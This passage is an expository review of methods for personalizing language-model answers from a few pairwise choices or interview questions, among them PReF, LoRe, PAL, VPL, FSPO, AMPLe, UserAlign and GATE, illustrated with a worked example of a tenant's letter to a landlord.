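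More base functions can represent more kinds of taste, but they require estimating more weights for each new user. On a version of PRISM with simulated choices, Shenfeld and colleagues gave PReF 40 answers from each new user and found little improvement beyond six functions. The patterns found by decomposing the training data also became much weaker after about the sixth.

PReF's developers then tested it on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the remaining 15, one answer was GPT-4o's normal reply and the other was a personalized revision of it. To make the revision, GPT-4o rewrote its reply in many combinations of styles, and PReF selected the version with the highest estimated reward. The volunteers didn't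 know that the two halves had different purposes.

The personalized answers had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is encouraging because PReF learned its base functions entirely from users simulated by GPT-4o, yet they were useful for real people. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent judgements would give, because some volunteers preferred the personalized answer almost every time while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

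The study also always compared a revised answer with an unrevised one. Some revisions, such as making an answer more engaging, might please almost anybody. Including a third answer, revised to suit the average volunteer, would have shown how much of the 67% came from fitting the individual.

### Other ways to share what earlier users taught

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum as PReF but requires a user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. A user who likes long letters can't have a negative weight on brevity, so LoRe needs another function that rewards length. LoRe also skips the decomposition. Instead, it learns one layer that turns the 4,096 numbers an existing reward model computes for each answer into a few shared rewards, and it learns the training users' weights at the same time. A new user's choices then determine only that user's weights.

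*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with distance from an ideal point. Suppose a tenant's ideal letter scores 0.4 on brevity and 0.5 on formality. Draft C has a squared distance of 0.02 from that ideal. A fifth draft that scored 0.9 and 1.0 would have a squared distance of 0.5, and the tenant would find it too curt and too stiff. Under weights of 2 and 1, that draft would beat C by 2.8 to 1.6. An ideal point can therefore express "short enough", which a weighted sum of brevity and formality cannot.

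PAL builds each user's ideal point by mixing a few prototypes that all users share. The system learns the prototypes beforehand, along with a map that determines which answers count as close together, so a new user's choices set only the proportions of the mixture. A second version of PAL makes the ideal point depend on the prompt and measures similarity by angle instead of distance. On the TL;DR summarization dataset, this version predicted 92% of new users' choices after ten examples from each. The task was easy, however, because the preference labels depended only on length. The system essentially had to learn whether each user always preferred the longer summary, as most did, or the shorter one.

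Variational preference learning (VPL) adapts to a new user without fitting any weights. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), an encoder network converts the user's choices into a latent code, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The reward model takes this code as input along with the prompt and the answer. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which reimplemented VPL, the encoder produces an average and a spread. During training, the system draws the code at random from the distribution they define. This exposes the reward model to codes between those of the training users, which should help it work for new users.

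In one of VPL's original tests, five users wanted a robot to put a bowl in different places at home. A single reward model learned the majority's choice, the desk, while VPL recovered all five preferences. But VPL may make poor use of additional answers. In the PReF comparison, it scored 80% after both 10 and 20 answers. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's codes barely changed as users supplied more examples.

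*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) introduces Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which combines an encoder like VPL's with a weighted sum like PReF's. For each choice, the encoder estimates the user's tastes and gives a variance, which is larger for less precise estimates. VRF then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. If two choices suggest values of 1 and 3 on some coordinate, with variances of 1 and 4, the combined estimate is 1.4, with a variance of 0.8. VRF compares the result with several typical taste profiles, each with its own reward function, and gives the closest profiles the most weight.

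The spread of a preference estimate inferred from choices indicates how much the system knows about a user. In PRISM, the spread was 0.24 for a participant with 19 consistent choices and 0.75 for one with three consistent choices. For two participants with ten choices each, it was 0.36 when the choices reflected two styles and 0.56 when they reflected five. A system could use the spread to decide whether to ask another question.

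*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts the user's choices directly into the prompt. The model receives several earlier questions, the two answers to each and the user's picks, then answers a new question. Ordinary models can already attempt this, but Singh and colleagues trained one to do it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on more than a million choices by simulated users, treating each user as a separate learning task. In one variant, the model first writes a description of the user, then answers using both the choices and the description.

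With 1,500 simulated users, FSPO beat the original Llama model 83% of the time, and the variant that wrote descriptions did so 90% of the time. The original model with the same choices in its prompt, but without FSPO's training, won only 63% of the time. Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who chose between pairs of answers and later judged replies to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO to the original Llama model 68% of the time, and to a second model 72% of the time. The second model had trained on varied answers from the same dataset but didn't personalize, so better general writing is a less likely explanation for FSPO's success than if FSPO had been compared only with the original model.

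The methods differ in what they learn beforehand and what they do with a new user's choices:

| Method | Learned beforehand | Choices from a new user | What happens to those choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Base reward functions | 10 to 20 | Logistic regression finds the weights |
| LoRe | Shared rewards, built on an existing reward model | About 4 on PRISM, 50 on TL;DR | The system fits non-negative weights |
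| PAL | Prototypes and a map of similar answers | 10 to 20 on TL;DR | The system fits the mixture of prototypes |
| VPL | Encoder and reward model | 5 to 20 in the PReF comparison | The encoder computes a code |
| VRF | Encoder, taste profiles and their reward functions | 1 to 9 in a test on PRISM | The encoder computes a distribution, which gives the weights |
| FSPO | A fine-tuned language model | 4 or 8 in a test on reviews | The choices become part of the prompt |

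### Results on the same real choices

The PReF and FSPO papers each include a study with people, but the studies used different writing models and questions, so their win rates don't show which method is better. PRISM allows a closer comparison because three teams have tested several of the methods on real participants' choices. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

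| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 61 | 60 | 78 |
| VPL | 58 | 59 | 68 |
| PAL | 59 | 61 | 71 |
| LoRe | 71 | 60 | 66 |
| PReF | not tested | not shown | 74 |
| VRF | not tested | 62 | not tested |

The teams divided the data differently and used different underlying models, so only numbers within a column are comparable. LoRe beat the shared model by ten points in its developers' test, showed no gain over it in the test by Lee and colleagues, and did twelve points worse in the test by Rezk and colleagues. VRF beat the shared model by less than two points, and fell slightly below it without a training rule that gives less influence to uncertain estimates.

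The game described earlier suggests one explanation. If PRISM participants mostly agree about which of two answers is better, a personal model can improve little on a shared one, and each weight it estimates from a few choices can introduce error. Personal models can do better when tastes clearly conflict. Rezk and colleagues also used a version of TL;DR in which users divided over a single style preference. There PAL predicted 87% of choices and LoRe 83%, compared with 74% for the shared model. But PReF (65%) and VPL (69%) did worse than the shared model, even with such strong disagreement between users.

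### What the methods assume about people's tastes

All these methods need new users to resemble earlier ones. PReF and LoRe assume, more specifically, that a few shared dimensions account for the differences between people. Much of the supporting evidence comes from data that researchers built to have this property. The Attributes users differed only in seven listed qualities. GPT-4 gave the patterns that PReF found in these users' choices names such as "Informal vs. Formal", which shows that PReF can recover a structure planted in the data, but not that real tastes have such a structure. In PersonalLLM, another common test, each simulated user is a mixture of ten reward models, so ten dimensions are always enough.

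The finding that six functions were nearly enough for PRISM is also weaker than it appears, because GPT-4o simulated the choices of the 1,500 people. A single model may well give them simpler preferences than they have.

If the base functions don't cover a user's preference, the regression can infer a wrong one instead. Suppose a tenant picks letter B over letter C because only B mentions the broken boiler. If no base function captures that detail, the regression will fit the choice using the features it has, and may infer that the tenant likes formality. The next letter will then be more formal, and may still leave out the boiler.

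PReF, LoRe and VRF also assume that a user's weights are the same for every prompt, although people may want brevity in a recipe but not in a story. The base functions depend on the prompt, so they can score the same length differently for a recipe and a story, but the weight a user gives to length is the same for both. FSPO has no fixed weights and could in principle learn which earlier choices matter for the current question.

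The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as random and independent. Someone who gets tired and keeps clicking the left-hand answer breaks this assumption. Simulated users are probably steadier than people, partly because researchers make them so. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4o every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Singh and colleagues discarded pairs for which the simulated user's choice depended on the order, and added details to vague personas until their choices became consistent. By their measure, this was equivalent to raising the rate at which a user repeats a choice from about 66% to about 97%.

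### The cost of earlier users' choices

A new PReF user needs to answer only 10 to 20 questions because many earlier users have already answered others. PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs. If one person judged only letters and another judged only notes, their choices could differ because of their tastes or because of the texts, and no one could tell which from the data. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so they didn't judge the same answers. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play 50 participants for each pair, which produced about 110,000 simulated choices but covered only 3% of the possible combinations of participant and pair. At half a minute per choice, people would need more than 900 hours to make that many.

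LoRe doesn't need different people to judge the same pairs, because it relates pairs through an existing reward model's representation of their text. In the PRISM test by Bose and colleagues, it learned its shared rewards from roughly 2,500 real choices by 643 people. Training the existing reward model had also required a large set of comparisons, though these didn't have to identify who made them. FSPO used over a million simulated choices. A developer pays for this data and training once and can spread the expense over every later user, so it matters less to a company with millions of customers than to a small one.

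Simulation makes the first stage much cheaper but limits the tastes later users can express. PReF's human study used base functions learned from seven qualities researchers had listed, and GPT-4o's revisions varied only those qualities.

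## How to choose the pairs, and how few are enough

Each choice between two answers gives a system at most one bit of information, enough to settle a question with two equally likely outcomes. Finding the best of 20 answers takes about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), so it needs at least five choices. Ranking all 20 needs at least 62 choices, because 20 answers have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

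Five choices are enough only if each one halves the number of answers that could still be the best. Usually a choice eliminates only the answer the user rejected. If the user might prefer the answers in any order, finding the best of 20 takes 19 comparisons, as in a knockout tournament, because every other answer has to lose at least once. A system can do better only if it knows how the answers resemble one another, because a choice between two answers then also counts against others the user hasn't read.

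Users' mistakes raise the minimum number of choices needed. If a user picks the answer they really prefer in 80% of choices, each choice carries 1 − H(0.8) = 0.28 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain a two-way outcome is. Finding the best of 20 answers reliably then takes about 16 choices instead of five, even if every question is ideal.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how many fewer choices a system needs when it knows how the answers relate. They give each answer a known position in a space of d dimensions and assume, as PAL does, that people prefer answers closer to their ideal point. This rules out most orders. In two dimensions, their formula allows only 17,006 orders of 20 answers, so the minimum for a complete ranking falls from 62 choices to 15. For n answers, the minimum grows in proportion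 to d log n, compared with n log n when any order is possible.

On average, the number of questions Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm asks is within a constant factor of d log n. It goes through the pairs one at a time and asks about a pair only if the earlier choices leave the result open. Each choice shrinks the region where the ideal point can be, so the algorithm can soon skip most pairs. Jamieson and Nowak compare this to an eye test. Millions of prescriptions are possible, but a doctor who keeps asking "better or worse?" can find a good one in a handful of questions, presumably because the doctor understands how the lenses relate.

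A system that picks its pairs at random loses almost all of this advantage. In two dimensions, it must ask about at least 135 of the 190 possible pairs to have an even chance of determining the whole order. These figures assume that users never make mistakes. Jamieson and Nowak also describe a version that tolerates errors and needs on the order of d log² n choices. The figures are also for complete rankings, while someone writing to a landlord needs only one good letter.

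### Which pair to ask about next

Active query selection means choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Suppose the letter-writer could be either of the two tenants from the last section. The first weights brevity at 2 and formality at 1, and the second weights them at 0.5 and 2. Asking about drafts C and D would be almost useless for telling which tenant is writing, because the first would pick C 97% of the time and the second 94%. Asking about A and B would be much better, because the first would pick A 67% of the time and the second 11%.

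Information gain measures the difference. It is the uncertainty of the choice before the system knows which tenant is choosing, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew. For A and B, this is 0.96 − 0.71, or about 0.26 bits. For C and D, it is about 0.003 bits. Even the gain for A and B is small, because the first tenant's choice between them is so unreliable.

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has to estimate preference weights for base functions that it learned from earlier users. It asks about the pair for which its prediction could be most wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues define a pair's uncertainty as

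U(d) = max over λ in C of | λ · d − λ_t · d |,

where d is the difference between the two answers' features, λ_t the current estimate of the weights, and C a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. After an approximation, ranking the pairs by U is the same as ranking them by

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ_s σ′(λ_t · d_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI.

The matrix H measures how thoroughly the earlier comparisons d_s have covered each direction. The slope of the logistic function, σ′, makes comparisons count more when their outcome was hard to predict, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

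Suppose PReF had to choose pairs from the four drafts, with β at 1. A and B would score highest, at 1.64, because their features differ most. Once the tenant picked A, that pair's score would drop to 1.31, and PReF would present C and D, which score 1.63. Comparing A with B tests how the tenant trades brevity against formality. C beats D on both qualities, so comparing those two tests whether the tenant likes the qualities at all. This second comparison makes sense for estimating weights for later prompts, but it does little to settle which letter to send, since hardly anyone would want D.

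PReF can also generate new pairs instead of searching a fixed pool. It calculates the direction in which the weights are least certain, then steers a model to write two answers at opposite ends of that direction. With simulated users, 15 chosen pairs worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

### Halving the possibilities

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces AMPLe, a method that starts with reward functions for a few named attributes, such as helpfulness and humour. Each user has a set of weights on these attributes, which can't be negative and add up to 1. AMPLe first treats all such sets of weights as equally likely. Then, much as in the game of twenty questions, it asks about the pair for which it estimates the user's two possible choices are closest to equally likely.

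After each choice, AMPLe multiplies its belief in all the weights that agree with the choice by 1 − γ and its belief in all the weights that contradict it by γ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number γ lies between 0 and 0.5 and allows for mistakes. The table applies this to the landlord's letter, with γ at 0.2:

| Share of weight on brevity | Best draft | At first | After A over B | After C over A |
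|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | B or C | 57% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.57 to 0.77 | C | 20% | 35% | 51% |
| Above 0.77 | A | 23% | 40% | 14% |

AMPLe would present A and B first because the possible weights split 57 to 43 over that pair, more evenly than over any other. The tenant with weights of 2 and 1 has a brevity share of 0.67. After two correct choices, AMPLe assigns a 51% probability to the range around that figure. If one choice had been a mistake, later choices could still restore the weights it counted against.

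An ordinary Bradley-Terry update also tolerates mistakes, but it favours weights that predict a choice by a wide margin, which can push the estimate towards extreme weights. Oh and colleagues prove that with random pairs such an estimate may never settle on the true weights. They prove that AMPLe's estimate does settle on them, but not how quickly. They tested AMPLe without human participants. In simulations with four attributes, the estimate took about 20 rounds to settle when the simulated users made no errors and 40 when they made some. Answers that used AMPLe's estimates beat answers based on the same update with random pairs 76% of the time.

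Roboticists found a weakness in halving when they used pairwise choices to teach robots. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) examines a related rule, volume removal, which favours questions that eliminate as many possible weights as they can whichever option the person picks. A question with two identical options ranks among the best possible under this rule because the person is equally likely to pick either one, even though the choice reveals nothing. Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the uncertainty about the person's choice that would remain even if the system knew their weights. When the options are identical, all of the uncertainty would remain, so the question scores zero.

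AMPLe probably shares the weakness in a milder form. Its rule depends on which answer each set of weights favours, but not on how strongly. Two letters that differ in a few words can therefore look like an ideal question even though the user can hardly tell them apart. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), people answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. They found the information-gain questions easier and gave fewer wrong answers to them, especially early on. They could not tell the options apart in several of the volume-removal questions.

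### UserAlign: the favourite against its strongest possible rival

UserAlign, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, searches one candidate pool for the best answer to one prompt. It doesn't learn weights for later use. A model writes half of the pool from the prompt alone. For the other half, it lists interests that different people asking the question might have, then writes an answer for each. This makes the pool more varied than repeated sampling would.

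UserAlign represents each answer y by features φ(y), scaled so that the distance between any two answers is at most 1. It assumes that the user's weights w have a length of at most S, which limits how strong a preference can be. After t choices, it finds the weights ŵ that make those choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. It also keeps a confidence set of all the weights that explain the choices nearly as well:

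Θ_t = { w : ‖w‖ ≤ S and L_t(w) ≤ L_t(ŵ) + β_t }, where L_t(w) = −Σ_s log σ(w · d_s).

Here d_s is the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. L_t(w) measures how poorly w fits the choices, and UserAlign discards w if L_t(w) exceeds L_t(ŵ) by more than β_t.

The first answer in the next pair is the current favourite, y₁, which has the highest reward under ŵ. The second is its strongest possible rival, the answer that could beat the favourite by the largest margin under any weights still in the set. That margin is

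B = max over y in the pool and w in Θ_t of w · (φ(y) − φ(y₁)).

If B is no greater than a tolerance ε, UserAlign stops and returns the favourite. Otherwise the user compares the two answers, and UserAlign updates the weights and the set.

Pădurean and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. According to Theorem 1, the returned answer is within ε of the best in the pool with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chance of failure that the developer picks. With at least that probability, the true weights are in the confidence set. B is the largest lead that any answer could have over the favourite under weights in the set, so the best answer's true lead is then at most B. UserAlign stops only when B is at most ε, so the favourite it returns is within ε of the best.

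Theorem 2 limits the number of questions to the order of ΩK² log(ΩK²), where K is the size of the pool and

Ω = S²κ (d + log(1/δ)) / max(ε, Δ)².

In this formula, d is the number of features, Δ is the smallest reward gap between two answers, and κ is at least 4 and grows when some choices are nearly certain. With 20 answers, 64 features, S = 3, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, ΩK² is at least 3.9 million. The theorem guarantees that the questions will end, but it isn't useful for planning a conversation.

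### Why UserAlign discards every contradicted weight

The margin β_t shows why the guaranteed version is so slow. Pădurean and colleagues set it to

β_t = 10d ln(St/(4d) + e) + 2(e − 2 + S) ln(1/δ).

With 64 features, S at 3 and δ at 0.05, the margin β_t is 662 before the first question. Each choice can add at most 3 to the difference between L_t(w) and L_t(ŵ), because rewards can't differ by more than S, so after t choices the difference is at most 3t. This bound first exceeds β_t at the 452nd choice, when 3t is 1,356 and β_t is about 1,354. Until then, the confidence set can't exclude any weights, whatever the user picks.

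Lee, Yun and Jun (2024) prove a tighter margin in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*. The same calculation with their formula gives 87 choices instead of 452, which is still far too many for a letter.

As long as the set excludes nothing, the strongest possible rival is the answer whose features are farthest from the favourite's. The guaranteed version can therefore ask about the same pair repeatedly. In one test, GPT-4o-mini simulated people choosing among 20 dinner suggestions. With ε at 0.5 or lower, the guaranteed version always reached the limit of 199 questions. The suggestion it returned had a win rate of 85% against the writing model's default answer, compared with 93% after 199 random pairs.

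UserAlign's practical version also discards every set of weights w that contradicts any of the user's choices, meaning that w · d_s is negative for some s. Each choice cuts the space of weights in two, and UserAlign discards the side that contradicts it. On the dinner suggestions, this version reached a win rate of 99% after an average of 19 questions.

The landlord example shows how quickly this can work. Assume for simplicity that the system knows the tenant likes both brevity and formality, and that A is the first favourite. B is its strongest possible rival, because someone who cared only about formality would much prefer B. The tenant picks A, so the weight on formality must be less than 0.77 times the weight on brevity. C is now the strongest possible rival. The tenant picks C, which, as before, puts the weight on formality above 0.30 times the weight on brevity. C has the highest reward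 for every ratio between 0.30 and 0.77, so UserAlign stops after two questions, without asking about D. (UserAlign doesn't really assume that users like any feature, so it would need a third question, A against D, to exclude someone who wanted a long, informal letter.)

These deductions hold only if both choices are right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the tenant with weights of 2 and 1 makes both right choices 40% of the time (0.67 × 0.60). A tenant with weights of 10 and 5 does so about 85% of the time.

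UserAlign can still return the right letter after an error. If the first tenant mistakenly picks B over A, UserAlign next compares B with C, and the tenant probably picks C. Across all possible paths, UserAlign returns C 65% of the time, A 27% and B 8%. When it doesn't return C, it usually returns A, which this tenant likes nearly as much. Users err most often when they like two answers almost equally, and those errors harm them least.

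What UserAlign gives up is the chance to recover. Once it has discarded the true weights, no later choice can bring them back, whereas AMPLe only lowers its belief in them. If the choices are so inconsistent that no weights survive, for example because the user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, UserAlign falls back on ŵ. The favourite then has no possible rival and the questions stop, although a contradiction is a good reason to ask more. (If developers have fixed the number of questions, UserAlign continues with random rivals.)

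Pădurean and colleagues defend this step by saying that their sessions are short and cover a single task, where people usually have "clear and stable preferences". That is plausible for someone who knows they want a vegetarian dinner, but someone with stable tastes can still choose wrongly between two similar dishes, and people's choices can vary from one occasion to the next. The assumption also conflicts with the paper's theory. With S at 3, the Bradley-Terry model gives the better answer at most a 95% chance of being chosen in any comparison, so even ten very easy choices would all be correct only 62% of the time. Theorem 1 doesn't cover the practical version for users who make such errors.

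### How many questions UserAlign saves

The tolerance strongly affects how soon UserAlign stops. The table shows averages for simulated users, with a pool of 20 dinner suggestions or 40 images. Win rates are again against the model's default answer.

| Tolerance ε | Questions, dinners | Win rate, dinners | Questions, images | Win rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 85% | 8 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 100% | 34 | 86% |
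| 0 | 19 | 99% | 49 | 95% |

With no tolerance, UserAlign needed as many questions as a knockout for the dinners and ten more for the images. The number of features probably explains this. With 64 features, some set of weights can put 20 answers in practically any order, so a choice between two of them seldom proves anything about the rest. Jamieson and Nowak's savings depend on having few dimensions. The four drafts had only two features, which is why D could be ruled out without a comparison.

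UserAlign saves questions by finding an answer that is good enough. In another simulation, it chose from 1,000 dinner suggestions. Identifying the best one would take at least ten questions even if the user made no errors, but UserAlign reached a win rate of 87% after five questions and 91% after ten. Many suggestions in a large pool will suit a given user better than the default answer, and finding one of them takes much less information than finding the best.

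### A test with 960 people

Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half played a character from a short description, and the other half followed their own tastes. Each person answered 10 questions about dinner suggestions or 20 about images. UserAlign picked the pairs for half the participants. For the rest, another method picked pairs at random, fitted weights to the choices and selected the answer with the highest estimated reward.

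Participants then compared the selected answer with the model's default answer, without knowing which method had selected it. They also compared the default answer with one drawn at random from the pool. These are the win rates for people who chose according to their own tastes:

| Answer selected by | Dinners, 5 questions | Dinners, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
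| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Chance, with no questions | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

Asking people to compare pairs made the largest difference, even when the pairs were random. Ten random pairs raised the win rate for dinners from 44% to 77%, and choosing the pairs with UserAlign added another nine points. The figures for UserAlign and random pairs each come from 120 people, so the nine-point gain is slightly less than twice its standard error. UserAlign's gain after five questions is about one standard error, and its gains for images are smaller still. Chance could explain any one of these gains over random pairs.

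The results were clearer among the people who played a character. For dinners, UserAlign led random pairs by 82.5% to 71.7% after five questions and by 89.2% to 78.3% after ten. For images, it led by 81.7% to 75.6% after ten questions and by 90.0% to 81.5% after 20. A written character may make choices more consistent, and UserAlign assumes that choices are consistent. But these participants judged how well an answer suited somebody else, so the table is better evidence about personalization.

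People had often already seen the selected answer, and perhaps picked it several times, before they compared it with the default. Some may have chosen it again out of familiarity or a wish to be consistent, which would have raised the win rates of both methods. This matters less for the gap between UserAlign and random pairs, although UserAlign may have benefited more because it shows its leading answer more often.

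The study shows that five or ten choices can be enough to find one good answer, but not that they can teach a system someone's tastes. Dinner suggestions had 64 features, and ten comparisons can provide evidence about at most ten directions in a 64-dimensional space. UserAlign doesn't need to learn about the other 54 because it only has to choose among 20 answers. It also treats each prompt separately, so a user who answered ten questions about tonight's dinner would have to start again tomorrow.

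### Starting from what other people chose

PReF asks new users fewer questions by drawing on earlier users' choices, and the same idea can guide which questions a system asks. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) introduces CAPE, which learns from complete preference profiles how tastes go together, for example that people who like detailed explanations often like worked examples too. CAPE asks a new user the most informative questions, then predicts the rest of their profile. Its predictions matched 81% of users' preferences, compared with 69% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions.

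CAPE needs those profiles before it can help anyone. CODuel, the method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), starts with no data and learns from one user after another. Puech et al. point out that UserAlign and the method in *T-POP* (2025) both learn each user from scratch, though T-POP uses a person's choices to steer decoding instead of selecting from a pool. CODuel fits a mixture of typical tastes to the choices of everyone it has already served. It starts from that mixture for each new user and adjusts its estimate as they choose.

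Puech and colleagues also add up how far the two answers in a pair fall short of the best one available, which UserAlign ignores. This matters because in a real conversation those two answers are the help that the user gets, so an informative pair can be a bad pair to show. For the tenant with weights of 2 and 1, the total shortfall for A and B is 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5. For A and C it is only 0.4, but both tenants would lean towards C, so the choice would reveal less about which of them was writing.

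An experiment tested CODuel as a tutor with six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. A language model played the students, who each asked 24 questions and chose between two answers every time. Some loss is unavoidable when a system must show two different styles, because only one can be the best. CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs, a little over half the reduction achieved by a reference system that used the best fixed weights for every student from the first question.

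To check the simulated students, two of the researchers read the same student profiles and judged 204 pairs on the students' behalf. The model agreed with one researcher on 74% of pairs and with the other on 73%, while the researchers agreed with each other on 70%.

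## The case for combining words and choices

In the methods described so far, the user volunteers words and the system asks for choices. A system can also ask questions in words and let the user answer the same way, or it can collect choices and turn them into a description the user can read.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, classify methods by whether they take examples or free-form text, and by whether they are passive, accepting whatever the user supplies, or interactive, choosing each question based on earlier answers.

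| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The user labels a given set of examples | The system picks the next example to label |
| Free-form text | The user writes a description | The system asks questions in words |

ChatGPT's custom instructions let users describe their preferences in writing, but the system doesn't ask them questions. UserAlign does ask, by having users choose between pairs of responses. Li and colleagues found no interactive method that let users answer in their own words, so they introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews the user.

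The tenant who wrote "short, but polite enough for a landlord" left open how much brevity to give up for formality. A model acting as an interviewer could ask, "If the letter can't be both, should it be short or formal?" This question tests the same trade-off as drafts A and B, without making the tenant read two letters. The model might then ask whether the landlord already knows about the problem. The tenant also has less to anticipate, because the model raises the issues.

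### Five minutes of questions

GATE involves no training. The system gives a language model the conversation so far and a description of the task, and tells it to write the most informative question it can. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question: an invented example for the user to judge, a yes-or-no question, and an open question, for instance about the user's hobbies. In early trials they let people converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself or strayed from the task, so they restricted it to one kind of question at a time.

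They then tested GATE on 388 people, each of whom did one task with one method for up to five minutes. The tasks were to say which of 16 articles they would like to read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, read each transcript, and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each item. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The main measure added up the improvement in this score minute by minute, which rewards methods that learn quickly.

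For comparison, 86 people described their preferences in writing instead of answering questions. In the article task, another 61 labelled real articles, which the system picked at random or for variety.

Open questions led to significantly better predictions than the alternatives for articles and email addresses. For the moral judgements, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between interviews and written descriptions. The email result reflects the descriptions as much as the questions, because GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with a description than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Only the invented examples gave significantly better email predictions than no information.

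Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Yes-or-no questions and labelling were the easiest. People who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they had covered their tastes in articles at 5.3 before they saw the test articles and 3.9 afterwards.

Much of GATE's advantage was speed, since the differences were less often significant at the end of the five minutes. Each combination of task and method had only 19 to 31 participants, so the tie on moral judgements could hide a moderate difference in either direction. The study also measured only prediction, and GPT-4 never wrote anything for the participants to judge.

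Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and repeated parts of the study with other models. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 on the article task, both at asking questions and at predicting answers. But it could get stuck on one topic. When one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. Even after the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked how running might help in an emergency.

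GPT-4o, a newer model, made predictions from the original transcripts. Open questions still gave the best predictions for articles but fell behind for email addresses, partly because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally than GPT-4 had. Today's models would probably ask better questions than either model, but they would also make better use of a hasty description, so the gap between the two methods could have widened or narrowed.

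Li and colleagues also had language models play the participants. For articles and email addresses, the methods ranked in much the same order as they did with people, but for moral judgements they did not.

### OPEN: words for the questions, arithmetic for the weights

GATE relies on the model to judge which question is informative, and keeps no explicit estimate of how much the user cares about each quality. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called OPEN, which instead uses GPT-4 for the language and a statistical procedure for the preference weights.

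GPT-4 first reads a description of the task, lists ten relevant features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then sets a starting estimate of the weight the user gives each feature. Every estimate averages zero, but the features GPT-4 ranked higher get a wider range of plausible values.

Next, OPEN forms imaginary options that each have two of the ten features, such as an article about science and politics. These 45 options make 990 possible pairs. OPEN picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, the measure from the previous section. GPT-4 turns this pair into a question and writes an example article for each option, and the user picks one.

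OPEN represents its belief as a crowd of "personas", each of which is one possible set of weights, p_i. When the user picks option a over option b, every persona receives the score

w_i = σ(p_i · φ(o_a) − p_i · φ(o_b)),

where φ(o_a) and φ(o_b) are the features of the two options. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that someone with those weights would have made that choice. OPEN rescales the scores to add up to 1, fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas, and draws a new crowd from it.

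Suppose there are only three personas, with weights for brevity and formality of (2, 1), (0.5, 2) and (1.25, 1.5), like the three tenants in the earlier example. If the user picks draft A over draft B, the personas' scores are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.33, which become 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 when rescaled to sum to 1. The average weight for brevity rises from 1.25 to 1.63, the average for formality falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the new personas cluster around these averages.

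Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on articles, with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the New York Times. OPEN's accuracy improved more over the five minutes than any alternative's, and each part of OPEN contributed. Accuracy improved less when GPT-4 chose which pairs to ask about, or when it made the predictions from OPEN's questions. It improved much less when participants compared lists of features without GPT-4's wording, and one of these participants reported being "thoroughly confused".

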